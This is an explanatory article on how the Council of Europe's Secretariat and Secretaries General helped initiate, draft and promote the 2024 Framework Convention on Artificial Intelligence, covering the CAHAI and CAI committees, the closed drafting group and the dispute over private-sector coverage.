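# The Council of Europe's Secretariat and Secretaries General in the Making and Promotion of the AI Convention

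## The Council of Europe, its secretariat and the AI Convention

The Council of Europe is an intergovernmental organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg, that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. On 17 May 2024, as Agence Europe reported, the foreign ministers of its member states adopted the first international treaty to regulate artificial intelligence, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Convention), whose full title also names human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States negotiated it, and only states and the European Union can join it. The organisation's permanent staff, the Secretariat, and the Secretary General who heads it had no vote at any stage, but they argued for a treaty, provided support for the negotiations, and have since been asking states to sign and ratify it.

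The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union and from the European Council, the EU's summit of national leaders, though people often confuse it with one or the other. Ten western European states founded it in London on 5 May 1949. Its 46 members are the 27 EU states and 19 others, among them the United Kingdom, Türkiye, Switzerland and Ukraine. Unlike the EU, it cannot pass laws that apply directly inside its member states, so it works mainly through treaties that each state decides whether to join. The best known is the European Convention on Human Rights, which all 46 members have signed up to, according to a Council of Europe leaflet on AI. The European Court of Human Rights oversees how they apply it.

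### Treaties that outsiders can join

When the ministers adopt a treaty, they settle its wording, but it does not yet bind any state. A state signs the treaty to declare that it intends to join, and consents to be bound only when it later ratifies, often after a vote in its national parliament. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it. A government can vote for a text in Strasbourg and then take no further action for years, so the officials still had much to do after the AI Convention was adopted in May 2024.

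Some Council of Europe treaties also accept states from outside Europe, and two of these deal with technology. Convention 108 (1981) protects people when computers process their personal data; the version updated by a 2018 protocol is called Convention 108+. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime (2001) brings national laws on computer crime closer together and helps police and prosecutors work across borders. Each has a standing committee in Strasbourg that now also deals with AI. In a speech in Vilnius in June 2024, Marija Pejčinović Burić, then Secretary General, presented both conventions as the model for the AI Convention. According to the transcript in EuroDIG's *Marija Pejčinović Burić* (2024), she called the Budapest Convention "the international gold standard in its field".

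The AI Convention's final clauses allowed the Council of Europe's 46 members, the EU and the non-member states that took part in the talks to sign from the first day. Once the treaty is in force, the Committee of Ministers may invite other states to join, but only if every existing party agrees.

### Who speaks for the Council of Europe

The Statute of the Council of Europe (1949), its founding treaty, names only two organs. The Secretariat serves both but is not itself an organ.

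The first organ is the Committee of Ministers, made up of the member states' foreign ministers or, for most business, their ambassadors in Strasbourg. Each state has one vote. The Committee is the Council's decision-making body. It considers new conventions, adopts the budget and can set up expert committees for particular jobs. It set up two for AI. The Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) studied from 2019 to 2021 whether a treaty was needed, and the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) then negotiated one.

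The second organ is the Parliamentary Assembly. Its members come from the national parliaments, with between two and eighteen per state depending on size. It debates and makes recommendations but cannot make a treaty. It called on the Committee of Ministers to draw up a binding instrument on AI and later published an opinion on the draft. It also elects the Secretary General and the deputy from candidates the Committee of Ministers puts forward.

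The Commissioner for Human Rights is also a separate office. The Assembly elects the Commissioner for a six-year term, and Michael O'Flaherty has held the post since 1 April 2024 (FSG, *Michael O'Flaherty elected Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights*, 2024). A headline about what the Council of Europe "wants" on AI could therefore refer to the views of the governments, the parliamentarians, the Commissioner or the staff, who did not always agree.

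### What the Secretariat may and may not do

Articles 36 and 37 of the Council of Europe's Statute make its staff independent of individual governments but accountable to them collectively. Every official solemnly declares that they will not seek or take instructions from any government, and the member states promise not to try to influence them. The Secretary General is responsible for all the Secretariat's work to the Committee of Ministers, on which every member state is represented. The Secretary General also drafts the annual budget, which the Committee adopts.

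The Secretariat's daily work is mostly serving committees by preparing papers, convening meetings and keeping the record. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a typical instruction from June 2023, in which the CAI told the Secretariat to organise informal meetings of its drafting group over the following six months to explore ways round the points still in dispute. The states gave this instruction and would make the decisions, but whoever arranges such meetings and prepares the papers for them has some say in which solutions are considered.

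Those two articles do not mention making speeches or lobbying foreign capitals. That part of the job depends on the Secretary General's political standing. According to the Council of Europe's page on the office, the Secretary General "leads and represents the Organisation" and is responsible for the strategic direction of its work programme, which leaves considerable room to set the agenda. For example, the Secretary General's Digital Agenda for 2022–2025 made AI one of the organisation's key strategic priorities while the treaty was still under negotiation.

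Long tenure also helps the Secretariat. Diplomats leave Strasbourg after a couple of years, while some senior officials have been there for decades. *The Secretariat of the Council of Europe*, on the independent site Europe Watchdog, credits these officials with "considerable influence" on the organisation for this reason. The claim is plausible, but the influence is hard to measure because officials would mostly exercise it in meetings with no public minutes.

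The AI Convention gives the Secretary General further tasks, nearly all of them clerical. As the treaty's depositary, the Secretary General keeps the official records, receives ratifications and declarations, notifies the other states of each one, and receives notice from any party that wants to leave. The Secretary General also passes proposed amendments on to the parties, but only a party, the Committee of Ministers or the Conference of the Parties (the regular meeting of the states that have joined) can propose them. The Secretary General has real discretion only in convening that conference "whenever necessary", and must convene it if a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers asks.

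### The officials

Pejčinović Burić won election in June 2019 and served a single term, from September 2019 to September 2024. She had been Croatia's foreign minister and deputy prime minister since 2017, and in that role had chaired the Committee of Ministers for six months in 2018, so she knew the body she would answer to. The treaty project began before her term. The Committee of Ministers had asked for a study in May 2019 and set up the CAHAI on 11 September, a week before she took over from the Norwegian Thorbjørn Jagland. The negotiation, adoption and opening for signature all fell within her term. She chose not to stand again, according to Agence Europe's *Alain Berset, first Swiss to become Secretary General of Council of Europe*.

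Alain Berset succeeded her on 18 September 2024, thirteen days after the treaty opened for signature, so his work on it as Secretary General has been to seek signatures and ratifications. Before that, he was a minister in the Swiss government from 2012 to 2023 and twice President of the Confederation. According to the Council of Europe's biography, he signed the Reykjavík Declaration for Switzerland at the organisation's 2023 summit. In that declaration, the heads of state and government committed to finishing the AI Convention "as a priority".

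Three people have served as Deputy Secretary General over the same years. Gabriella Battaini-Dragoni of Italy was first elected in 2012. Her successor, from 1 March 2021, was Bjørn Berge of Norway (PACE's *Bjørn Berge elected Deputy Secretary General of the Council of Europe*).

 Tanja Gonggrijp, previously the Dutch ambassador to the organisation, took over from Berge on 1 September 2026.

The Directorate General of Human Rights and Rule of Law, one of the Secretariat's main departments, is responsible for AI. Christos Giakoumopoulos ran it from 2017 to 2024, throughout the negotiation of the Convention. Gianluca Esposito has been Director General since 1 August 2024. He joined the organisation in 1995, spent six years as a lawyer at the International Monetary Fund, and came to the post from the Secretary General's private office, according to the Council of Europe's *Director General Gianluca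 Esposito*.

Jan Kleijssen, Director of Information Society and Action against Crime, was one level down and made the early public case for a binding treaty. A Dutch lawyer, he had joined the organisation in 1983 and run the Secretary General's private office from 1999 to 2004. According to Leiden University's *Jan Kleijssen*, his directorate had about 200 staff and covered AI, data protection, cybercrime, terrorism, prisons and corruption. The staff who looked after Convention 108 and the Budapest Convention therefore worked for the same director as those who took on AI.

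Hanne Juncher, whose background is in anti-corruption work and judicial reform, was in charge of that directorate by 1 September 2023, as the staff chart of that date shows (Council of Europe's *Directorate General Human Rights and Rule of Law (DGI)* (2023)). The chart from a year later lists her as head of the Directorate of Security, Integrity and Rule of Law, as the directorate was renamed after a reorganisation (Council of Europe's *Directorate General Human Rights and Rule of Law (DGI)* (2024)).

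Kristian Bartholin, a Danish lawyer who became head of the Digital Development Unit and secretary of the CAI in 2022, was the official closest to the drafting. He had spent most of the previous decade working on counter-terrorism, also as a committee secretary, according to the OECD's *Kristian Bartholin*. A committee's secretary is a member of staff, unlike its chair. Thomas Schneider, who chaired the CAI, was a Swiss government official.

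### The treaty and its timeline

The AI Convention, number 225 in the Council of Europe's treaty series (2024), aims to keep activities throughout an AI system's life, from design to decommissioning, consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sets out principles on dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation. Each party must "adopt or maintain" measures to give effect to them, so a state whose existing law already does this need not pass a new one. Where a system significantly affects someone's rights, that person should have enough information to contest the decision and an authority to complain to. Parties must also assess and reduce risks, and consider whether some uses call for a ban or moratorium. These duties cover public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, the disputed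 private-sector clause lets each party choose between applying the treaty's own principles and taking "other appropriate measures". The treaty does not cover national defence or most research on unreleased systems, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. No international court enforces the treaty. Each party sets up its own oversight body and reports to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining.

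All 46 members negotiated the text. The five observer states (Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico and the United States), which have standing access to the organisation's work, also took part, as did the EU and six other non-member states (Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay). The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) reported 21 signatures by the treaty's second anniversary. The only ratification by then was from the EU, which does not count towards the three.

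Most of the dates below up to March 2024 come from the committee papers that Stoyanova collected. The signature and ratification dates come from the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16–17 May 2019 | Ministers meeting in Helsinki back a study of a possible legal framework for AI |
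| 11 September 2019 | Committee of Ministers sets up the CAHAI |
| 17 December 2020 | CAHAI publishes its feasibility study |
| April 2022 | CAI, the negotiating committee, holds the first of its ten plenary sessions |
| May 2023 | Reykjavík summit calls for the treaty "as a priority" |
| March 2024 | CAI finishes the draft |
| 17 May 2024 | Foreign ministers adopt the AI Convention in Strasbourg |
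| 5 September 2024 | Treaty opens in Vilnius; nine states and the EU sign |
| 18 September 2024 | Berset succeeds Pejčinović Burić |
| 11 February 2025 | Canada and Japan sign |
| 15 May 2026 | EU ratifies in Chișinău, the first to do so |
| 15 June 2026 | Albania becomes the 21st signatory |

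## Making the case for a binding treaty, 2018–2022

In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a lecture at Leiden University, Kleijssen (2023) said, "I pushed hard for the Council also to address AI governance," without giving dates or details. By then the former director represented ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI. Records from 2019 show that he argued for a legal instrument, but also that his Secretary General did so more openly.

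### How the idea reached the ministers

Several parts of the organisation were already producing non-binding texts on AI when Thorbjørn Jagland was Secretary General. Its commission on the efficiency of justice adopted an ethical charter for AI in the courts in December 2018. The Committee of Ministers issued a declaration on manipulation by algorithms in February 2019, and another committee was finishing a recommendation on algorithms and human rights.

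At a conference in Helsinki on 26 February 2019, Jagland listed this work and called for more, including "the possibility of a binding Framework Convention" (Jagland, 2019, *High level Conference*). Kleijssen was more guarded in the conference's closing remarks. He said the organisation would look for gaps in existing law, continue writing guidance for particular sectors and "explore the feasibility of a legal instrument" (Kleijssen, 2019, *Governing the Game Changer*).

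The foreign ministers took up the idea in May, and the CAHAI was set up in September, shortly before Jagland left office. Its instructions, which did not mention a treaty, were to consult widely and examine the "feasibility and potential elements" of a legal framework for AI. The first mandate ran only to the end of 2019, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting of the Ministers' Deputies on 11 September 2019* (2019), and a later version extended it to the end of 2021.

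Kleijssen's claim is plausible, but others were also involved. Finland hosted the conference, and the CAHAI's first chair thanked France for supporting the committee's creation. In an earlier account, summarised in Digital Watch's *Human rights & AI wrongs*, Kleijssen traced the committee to the Helsinki conference and the agreement of 47 governments. Public speeches are not enough to establish who inside the Secretariat first proposed a treaty.

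### Kleijssen's argument

Kleijssen began his case with the ethical charters that governments and companies were then publishing in large numbers. He thought they were useful for working out what the law should cover. But "we cannot go to court and invoke an ethical standard", he said in Tech For Good's *Human Rights In The Age Of AI*, an undated interview that seems to be from early 2022. In Helsinki he had pointed to medicine, where ethical debate led to a binding convention in 1997 and then a protocol banning human cloning.

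This argument has a gap, because a framework convention mostly obliges states to pass or keep suitable laws, and whether a citizen can sue depends on those laws. Citizens also already had binding rights under the European Convention on Human Rights, which applies whatever the technology, as the CAHAI noted in the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020). Kleijssen therefore needed to show that existing rights were too general, or too hard to enforce, when a computer system was involved.

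He was particularly worried about governments, because they use AI to make decisions that people cannot avoid. The interview gives a British example from 2020, when pupils could not sit their final school exams because of the pandemic. An algorithm set their grades based partly on their schools' past results and marked down about 40% of teachers' predictions. The government dropped the results and used the teachers' predictions instead.

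Most member states had no settled position on AI, he said, and ministries within the same country disagreed. Justice ministries leaned towards common rules. The main resistance he described came from economics ministries, some of which feared that rules would hold back innovation "in the race with the US and China".

Kleijssen (2022) responded in *Keynote 02 2022*, a talk to EuroDIG, the yearly European forum on internet governance. He argued that the pharmaceutical industry is one of the most tightly regulated in the world, yet it produced a COVID-19 vaccine in record time. He added that common rules would put companies on an equal footing and make the public more willing to trust their products. The vaccine example shows that strict rules and fast innovation can coexist. But it is little evidence of how much rules would burden a young industry, or of whether firms elsewhere would gain if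 only Europe had them, which was what the ministries actually feared. Kleijssen admitted in the same talk that "a bit of a concern" remained.

A treaty that spread beyond Europe would partly address that fear, and he had precedents for one. Convention 108 dates from when most countries had no data protection law. He called it the grandmother of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. The Budapest Convention had parties on every continent, and in 2021 the Council of Europe provided training and other support on cybercrime in more than 130 countries.

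By the end of 2021 the two treaties had 55 and 66 parties. The Council of Europe then had 47 members, so at least eight parties to the first treaty and 19 to the second came from outside it. That is wide reach for a regional organisation, but it took forty years for the first treaty and twenty for the second. The precedents also provide little evidence of whether the US or China would accept limits on an industry they were competing to lead.

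### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Kleijssen took his main example from his own country, the Netherlands, where the tax authority used an automated system to look for fraud among parents who received childcare benefit. The system wrongly flagged thousands of them. By his account, foreign surnames and spelling mistakes on forms counted against people. Officials then demanded the money back at short notice. He described a single mother of three with €1,000 a month who had to repay €100,000 within six months. Courts rejected the parents' appeals, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

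Kleijssen gave higher figures each time. In the interview he cited over 20,000 families and more than 1,000 children taken into care. At EuroDIG in June 2022 he spoke of some 26,000 families and 1,600 children, and in Leiden a year later of up to 35,000 people accused and some 3,000 children. Statistics Netherlands counted 1,115 children of affected parents taken into care between 2015 and 2020, and 1,675 once it included 2021. Kleijssen's first two figures for children roughly match those counts. The third, 3,000, is far above both counts, and he gave no source for it.

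The cause of the removals is also less clear than he suggested in the interview, where he said the authorities took the children because they regarded the parents as fraudsters. In 2022, Statistics Netherlands compared the affected families with similar ones and did not find that the scandal had made child-protection measures more likely.

At EuroDIG, Kleijssen overstated the algorithm's role in the affair. He said that many things had gone wrong, but that the affair "originated in the use of artificial intelligence system" that nobody had properly tested. The tax authority's risk model selected applications for officials to check, and the officials decided what to do about them. They applied the benefits law so strictly that a small error could cost a family a whole year's payments, and the highest administrative court accepted that interpretation until 2019. Investigators working by hand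 also targeted the clients of particular childcare agencies.

The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body of constitutional lawyers, reviewed the scandal in 2021 at the Dutch parliament's request. According to Kleijssen, its opinion said that algorithms had "systemised" discriminatory practices, which is a narrower claim than saying they caused the scandal. The scandal is good evidence for testing such systems, telling people about them and letting a human review the outcome, but a treaty on AI would not have changed the repayment rule that ruined many of the families.

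### What the leadership asked of the CAHAI

The CAHAI first met in Strasbourg on 18 November 2019. Kleijssen and a fellow director, Claudia Luciani, chaired the session until the states elected Gregor Strojin of Slovenia that afternoon, according to the Council of Europe's *Abriged Meeting Report* (2019).

Gabriella Battaini-Dragoni, the Deputy Secretary General, opened the meeting. She said that the number of ethical charters on AI had grown from four or five in 2006 to nearly two hundred, and that it was time "to look beyond charters". According to the speech on the Council of Europe's website, she told the delegates that their task was to say what a "binding legal framework might look like if we choose to follow that path". The ministers' instruction had said only "legal framework", so "binding" went further, though she left the choice open.

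She also asked them how ambitious they should be, whether there should be a framework convention, how anyone would check that states and companies kept to new standards, and whether self-regulation was enough for some uses of AI. She wanted specific proposals in a progress report by May 2020. She replied to those who worried about innovation that one set of rules for the whole continent would be better for companies than many local ones, and that clear standards would help settle who was liable when a product did harm.

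Pejčinović Burić was careful in public. In an undated statement in *Towards an application of AI based on human rights*, she said she looked forward to the outcome of the committee's work and recalled that the organisation's standards had become "global benchmarks" before.

She went further in opening the CAHAI's third meeting, held online in December 2020. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2021), she said the draft feasibility study showed a need for rapid action. Some law already applied to AI, but the many texts were hard to interpret together, and gaps remained on technical robustness and transparency. A participant's notes, Istanbul Bilgi University's *CAHAI 3rd Plenary Meeting* (2020), also record her saying that ethical norms were important but not binding. She does not call outright for a treaty in either record. At the same session, Rik Daems, the president of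 the Parliamentary Assembly, explicitly asked for an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts.

### A seat for the companies

Technology companies also took part, through a partnership that Kleijssen had initiated. In March 2016 the member states had adopted an internet strategy that called for more dialogue with the industry, which gave him the opportunity. On 8 November 2017 Jagland exchanged letters with eight firms, among them Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, and with six industry associations. According to the Council of Europe's *Ceremonial Signature*, he called it the first time the organisation had given "a formal, institutional role to the private sector".

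The group grew to 21 when Intel, the engineers' association IEEE and three others joined, and to 26 by mid-2022. The partners promised to respect human rights online. According to Digital Watch's *Council of Europe expands cooperation with internet companies*, they got in return a better understanding of the organisation's legal work, a chance to raise public trust and, most usefully, a place in discussions with governments that were shaping internet policy.

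Partner companies spoke at the CAHAI's first meeting, a year before the committee had settled on any conclusions. At the third meeting, Microsoft's vice president for European government affairs, Casper Klynge, was one of the four opening speakers, alongside the Secretary General. Civil society groups such as Access Now and AlgorithmWatch also took part in the committee's work.

Kleijssen also benefited. Klynge spoke in favour of a legal framework, and Kleijssen could tell doubtful governments that the participating companies were "very much in favor of regulation, good regulation". The companies could still argue about what good rules should say, and they could now do so inside the committee.

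### What the CAHAI found, and who agreed

Kleijssen said in both his later talks that CAHAI had been unanimous, but he dated this to the end of 2020 in one and to December 2021 in the other. The committee's papers show two unanimous decisions, on different matters.

On 17 December 2020 the CAHAI unanimously adopted the feasibility study. It had found that no international legal instrument dealt specifically with AI and that existing law left gaps. It asked the ministers to let it work out the elements of a legal framework, which "could include a binding legal instrument" along with non-binding ones.

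The word "could" resulted from a disagreement among states. The Netherlands, Sweden, Canada and Israel wanted the study to present the options without recommending one. Belgium, Germany, Hungary, Poland and Russia supported a binding instrument, possibly with non-binding texts as well. Estonia wanted a clear message that still took the doubts into account, and Strojin agreed that too many options might leave the committee with nothing to deliver.

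The Dutch delegation was among the most sceptical. It said hard law was not necessarily the best solution and proposed working from the bottom up to learn which rules were needed and at what level. It also wanted the study to allow for automating routine administrative decisions. That same day, a parliamentary committee in The Hague published *Unprecedented Injustice*, its report on the benefits scandal.

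Secretariat staff worked on the text throughout. According to the notes from Istanbul Bilgi University, they explained on the second morning how they had merged the first day's comments into the draft. They also wrote the meeting report, which set out the national positions for the group that would work on the next text. The record does not show whether they favoured any side in doing so.

The second decision came a year later, at the CAHAI's last meeting. The committee unanimously adopted its list of elements for a legal framework, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Meeting Report and List of Decisions* (2021). This time it committed itself on the framework's form, which, according to the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022), should be "a legally binding transversal instrument", meaning one that covers AI in all sectors.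 Russia added a statement that questioned only the need for a further instrument on the public sector.

The CAHAI wanted the treaty to:

- apply to public bodies and private companies alike;
- set basic principles and leave out technical detail;
- sort AI systems by risk, with the option of banning or suspending those whose risks nothing else could reduce;
- give people a right to human review of public decisions in which AI played a part, with some exceptions;
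- make it easy for states outside Europe to join, for which the committee cited Convention 108 and the Budapest Convention, as Kleijssen did.

Kleijssen was therefore right that the states were unanimous in both 2020 and 2021. In 2020 they agreed that existing law was insufficient, but they did not agree until 2021 that the remedy should be binding.

Even then the ministers did not commit to a binding treaty. They told the new committee, the CAI, to negotiate a framework that was "conducive to innovation" and that "can be composed of a binding legal instrument", according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*. In June 2022, two months into the CAI's work, Kleijssen said that virtually all member states now favoured a treaty, but he could only "very much hope" that the result would be binding.

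## Serving the negotiations and keeping non-European states in them, 2022–2024

At the CAI's first meeting, in April 2022, Deputy Secretary General Bjørn Berge asked for a new framework convention that would set important standards "across our continent—and even beyond", as the Budapest Convention had. Global Partners Digital, a civil society group that sat in on the talks, reported his appeal in *Why the EU should reconsider its stance* (2022). High standards and wide membership proved hard to combine, because some of the non-European states the Council of Europe most wanted preferred a narrower treaty.

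### Writing the drafts

The Secretariat brought its own paper to that first session. It outlined principles on bias, data protection, human agency and accountability, and suggested special rules for public bodies. By the second session, in September 2022, delegates had a "zero draft", a first text that committed no one. Although it was called the chair's draft, Thomas Schneider and the Secretariat presented it together, and delegations thanked both for preparing it, according to the Council of Europe's *2nd Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2023).

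Later drafts came from the chair, Schneider, "with the assistance of the Secretariat", a phrase that does not show who wrote what. The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023), published that July, uses an asterisk to mark provisions that he and the Secretariat had drafted and the committee had not yet discussed. All but three of the first 25 articles carry one. More than a year into the talks, the states were still working mostly from language that Schneider and the Secretariat had proposed. That language drew on the states' earlier comments, and the states could still change all of it.

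The provision on banning dangerous uses of AI shows how far a text could move:

- **September 2022.** The zero draft defined some practices that might be prohibited, such as certain kinds of emotion recognition and social scoring (rating people by their behaviour). It also allowed a ban or moratorium on other systems that posed an unacceptable risk.
- **July 2023.** The named practices had gone. Each party would have to "put in place mechanisms for a moratorium or ban" or other measures against uses considered incompatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.
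- **May 2024.** Under Article 16 of the adopted treaty, a party has only to "assess the need" for a ban or other measures, and it decides for itself which uses are incompatible.

The July wording had an asterisk, so the chair and the Secretariat had proposed the version without the list. The final weakening came later, during the states' negotiations. The drafting sessions were confidential, so it is unclear which governments asked for either change. Stoyanova compared the published drafts and found that the treaty's concrete level of protection fell during the talks.

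The staff also worked with David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute in London on HUDERIA, a method for assessing an AI system's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In September 2022 HUDERIA could still have become part of the treaty, but in January 2023 the committee decided to keep it separate and non-binding. The committee told the Secretariat to prepare a revised draft and present it after the treaty negotiations ended.

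The Secretariat and the chair finished the revised zero draft only a week before the January session, and the committee asked for papers "well in advance" in future, according to the Council of Europe's *3rd Plenary Meeting, Meeting Report* (2023).

The EU caused the longest delay. The European Commission was still negotiating the AI Act, the EU's own law on AI, and did not want a treaty to get ahead of it. In August 2022 it told EU governments to hold back, and in September the EU said that neither it nor its member states could yet take official positions on the draft. As a result, 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 members could only ask questions. Kleijssen replied on Twitter that the EU law's focus on the market was exactly why the Strasbourg talks were needed, "in parallel, complementary and urgent".

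The Commission got its negotiating mandate in November, and the session planned for that month moved to January. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which is based on interviews with unnamed people, dates the start of serious negotiation to spring 2023. The target completion date slipped from September 2023 to March 2024.

### How eleven outside states came to the table

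The five observer states, including the United States, could attend from the start under the CAI's terms of reference. Israel, which had asked to take part, according to Kleijssen, could also attend. None of the six could vote. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Peru and Uruguay joined later.

In September 2022, Kleijssen made the political case for including non-European states. He told the committee that there was a rare "window of opportunity" to set standards with global reach, and that states which respected neither democracy nor human rights might otherwise set them. In return, some of the non-European delegations asked for a discussion of the draft's overall direction before going through it in detail, and for a treaty that reflected their views as well as Europe's.

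Schneider and the Secretariat then promoted the project at international meetings. In late 2022 they went to the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Addis Ababa and an OECD ministerial meeting in Gran Canaria. They reported "very useful exchanges" with delegates from South America, Africa and Asia.

Pejčinović Burić addressed ministers at the United Nations in September 2023. She listed the participants so far and said that several more countries from outside Europe had applied for observer status. She added that the organisation would welcome others that shared its aims and values, and that she hoped countries in the room would consider joining. She conceded that the treaty was "being drafted in Europe" but said it could foster global cooperation.

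By February 2024, Pejčinović Burić could name all eleven non-member states in the negotiations. Pejčinović Burić (2024), *Opening ceremony of the Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a speech at a conference in Kranj, Slovenia, called the treaty "made in Europe, but open to the world". The talks were nearly over, so she was mainly asking countries from other continents to ratify the result.

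It is hard to say how much these appeals achieved. Some countries had applied before the UN speech, so the speech cannot explain their interest. The earlier trips may have helped in South America, home to three of the five latecomers. No African state took part, despite the visit to Addis Ababa.

Hoxtell's interviewees said the Biden administration wanted the first binding AI treaty to suit American interests, and saw it as a way for democracies to agree on responsible government use of AI, partly with China in mind. The United States therefore needed little persuading to attend, but it was harder for the officials to work out what it would take for the US to sign.

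### The closed drafting group

In September 2022 the committee set up a drafting group open only to "potential Parties", meaning the EU and the states that could later join the treaty. Non-member states could therefore help write the text even though they had no vote in the committee. Civil society groups, companies and academics could attend only the plenary sessions, to which the drafting group reported.

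In January 2023 the news site Euractiv reported that the United States had requested the closed group so that countries' positions would not become public. According to the extract of its report in Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the committee had taken no formal decision, but the Secretariat had put the US proposal in the minutes "as if the decision had been taken". Unnamed sources told Euractiv that Washington had pressed the Secretariat, which wanted an American signature.

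The official papers contradict the claim about the minutes. The Council of Europe's list of decisions from the September session includes the drafting group and its membership. The Secretariat prepared that list, so it would not be enough evidence alone, but the committee adopted it before closing the session. The committee returned to the question in January and upheld the decision. Any delegation that thought the staff had invented it could have said so then.

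The papers say only that "some Delegations" preferred a smaller group, which neither confirms nor rules out American pressure. Officials told Hoxtell that governments wanted quicker and more candid talks because their positions had been leaking, which is close to the motive Euractiv reported.

Six observers reopened the question in January with a letter asking to join the drafting group or at least to watch it work. They were AlgorithmWatch, the Conference of INGOs, Homo Digitalis, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), Fair Trials and the Istanbul Bar Association. Four member states supported closer observation.

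Schneider replied that involving outside groups in a treaty had never meant opening every meeting to them. He said these groups had contributed extensively to the CAHAI's work and that the zero draft built on that work. He and the Secretariat proposed holding a plenary before and after every drafting meeting. Observers could suggest wording at the first plenary and would receive the new text, with reasons for the changes, within days of the drafting meeting. They could then comment again up to and during the next plenary. The committee endorsed this plan.

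Marc Rotenberg, the founder of CAIDP, and his colleagues Merve Hickok and Karine Caunes objected two weeks later in Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023). They said that the committee had gone behind closed doors "at the urging of non-Member States", against its own terms of reference. They thought it was wrong to follow the precedent of the Budapest Convention, which was about police cooperation. The better precedent, in their view, was the update of Convention 108, which was about fundamental rights and had involved civil society. They argued that an organisation that demanded transparency from AI systems should negotiate openly.

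Schneider's plan to hold a plenary before and after each informal drafting meeting would have answered part of this criticism if the committee had kept to it. But in June 2023 the CAI ordered drafting meetings that were to run until December, and the next plenary was not until October. Euractiv expected four or five such meetings, too many to hold a plenary before and after each.

Hoxtell's interviewees also said that observers had little time to comment on the drafting group's papers and could not freely consult their own members about them, because the papers were confidential. Some observers repeated their written comments aloud in the plenary to make sure that governments had noticed them.

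Hoxtell credits civil society with helping to secure the duty to assess risks and impacts, and with wording that activities exempted for national security must still respect international human rights law. But observers could not see which governments resisted their proposals, or answer those governments when it mattered.

### The dispute over private companies

Some delegations had argued as early as September 2022 that the treaty should focus on public bodies. According to Hoxtell, the United States could accept binding rules for government use of AI and for companies working on a government's behalf, but no others. Congress had not decided how to regulate the industry, and the administration did not want a treaty to set rules before Congress did. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the US position.

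At the plenary that ended on 2 June 2023, the US proposed putting this into the treaty through an "opt-in". By default, the treaty would cover only AI used by or for the state, but a party could declare that it would also apply the treaty to private companies. The European Commission preferred an "opt-out", in which the treaty would cover companies unless a state exempted them. A government would then have to exempt its companies openly, whereas under an opt-in it could leave them out by doing nothing.

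Euractiv reported the proposal a few days later in *EU's AI ambitions at risk*. The article says that the Secretariat had "so far indulged the idea" to get as many states as possible into the treaty, but does not say how Euractiv knew this. It also cites a single unnamed source who thought the organisation might be hoping for American money to promote the treaty, as it already received for the Budapest Convention. The Secretariat does not appear to have responded publicly.

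The claim that the staff were accommodating is believable, because keeping the US involved was in the organisation's interest and many governments had the same priority. Hoxtell lists Germany, France and Spain among the EU states that put broad participation ahead of an ambitious text. The suggestion about money is much weaker.

The draft that Schneider and the Secretariat published the next month also complicates Euractiv's account. The officials may have listened sympathetically to the US, but the draft's article on scope did not include the American opt-in and applied to any AI system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, whoever ran it.

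Kleijssen had retired from the Council of Europe at the end of January 2023, when Schneider thanked him for his "key role" in getting the organisation to take up AI. Five months later he told an audience in Leiden that he and Catelijne Muller were representing ALLAI, the group she had founded, in the negotiations. He could not discuss the draft because the talks were confidential, but the argument over scope was already public. He said that leaving out private companies would be like making state nuclear plants follow safety rules while exempting private ones.

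The comparison is a good argument against the idea that risk depends on who owns a system, because a biased program for screening job applicants does the same harm in a ministry as in a private firm. But the American objection was mainly about who should make rules for companies, and when. A state can refuse to regulate its industry by treaty and still regulate it by domestic law. Kleijssen's point is strongest where no such law exists, and at the time the US had no general law on AI.

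The Commission was still opposing the exemption in early 2024, according to Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector*. Article 3(1) of the treaty ended the dispute. It applies the full rules to a company working for a public authority, such as one that runs a ministry's benefits software.

The private-sector clause covers everything else companies do, such as selling a recruitment tool to a private employer. Every party must "address risks and impacts" from these activities in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. When it signs or ratifies, it must declare whether it will do this by applying the treaty's principles and obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures". It may change its declaration at any time, but it may not use the clause to limit its existing human rights obligations.

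Hoxtell concludes that the opt-in approach won. That is mostly right, because no state has to apply the treaty's detailed rules to private companies. But the clause requires more than the US proposal of June 2023, under which a state that made no declaration would have had no duty concerning private companies. The Commission had pushed for the compulsory declaration, which at least records each government's choice.

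The weak point is the phrase "other appropriate measures", which the treaty does not define. A government could point to modest or voluntary measures and say it had complied, and no court could rule otherwise under the treaty.

### Praise and regret inside the organisation

The CAI finished the text on 14 March 2024. The next day Pejčinović Burić called this "an extraordinary achievement". In the Council of Europe's published statement, she said the text "strikes the right regulatory balance" precisely because governments, experts, industry and civil society had all contributed to it.

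Her explanation leaves out how unequal those contributions were, since only governments and the EU had been in the drafting group. Industry had little reason to push hard. According to Hoxtell, companies saw early on that the treaty would place no new direct duties on them, and far fewer of their representatives came to the plenaries after July 2023.

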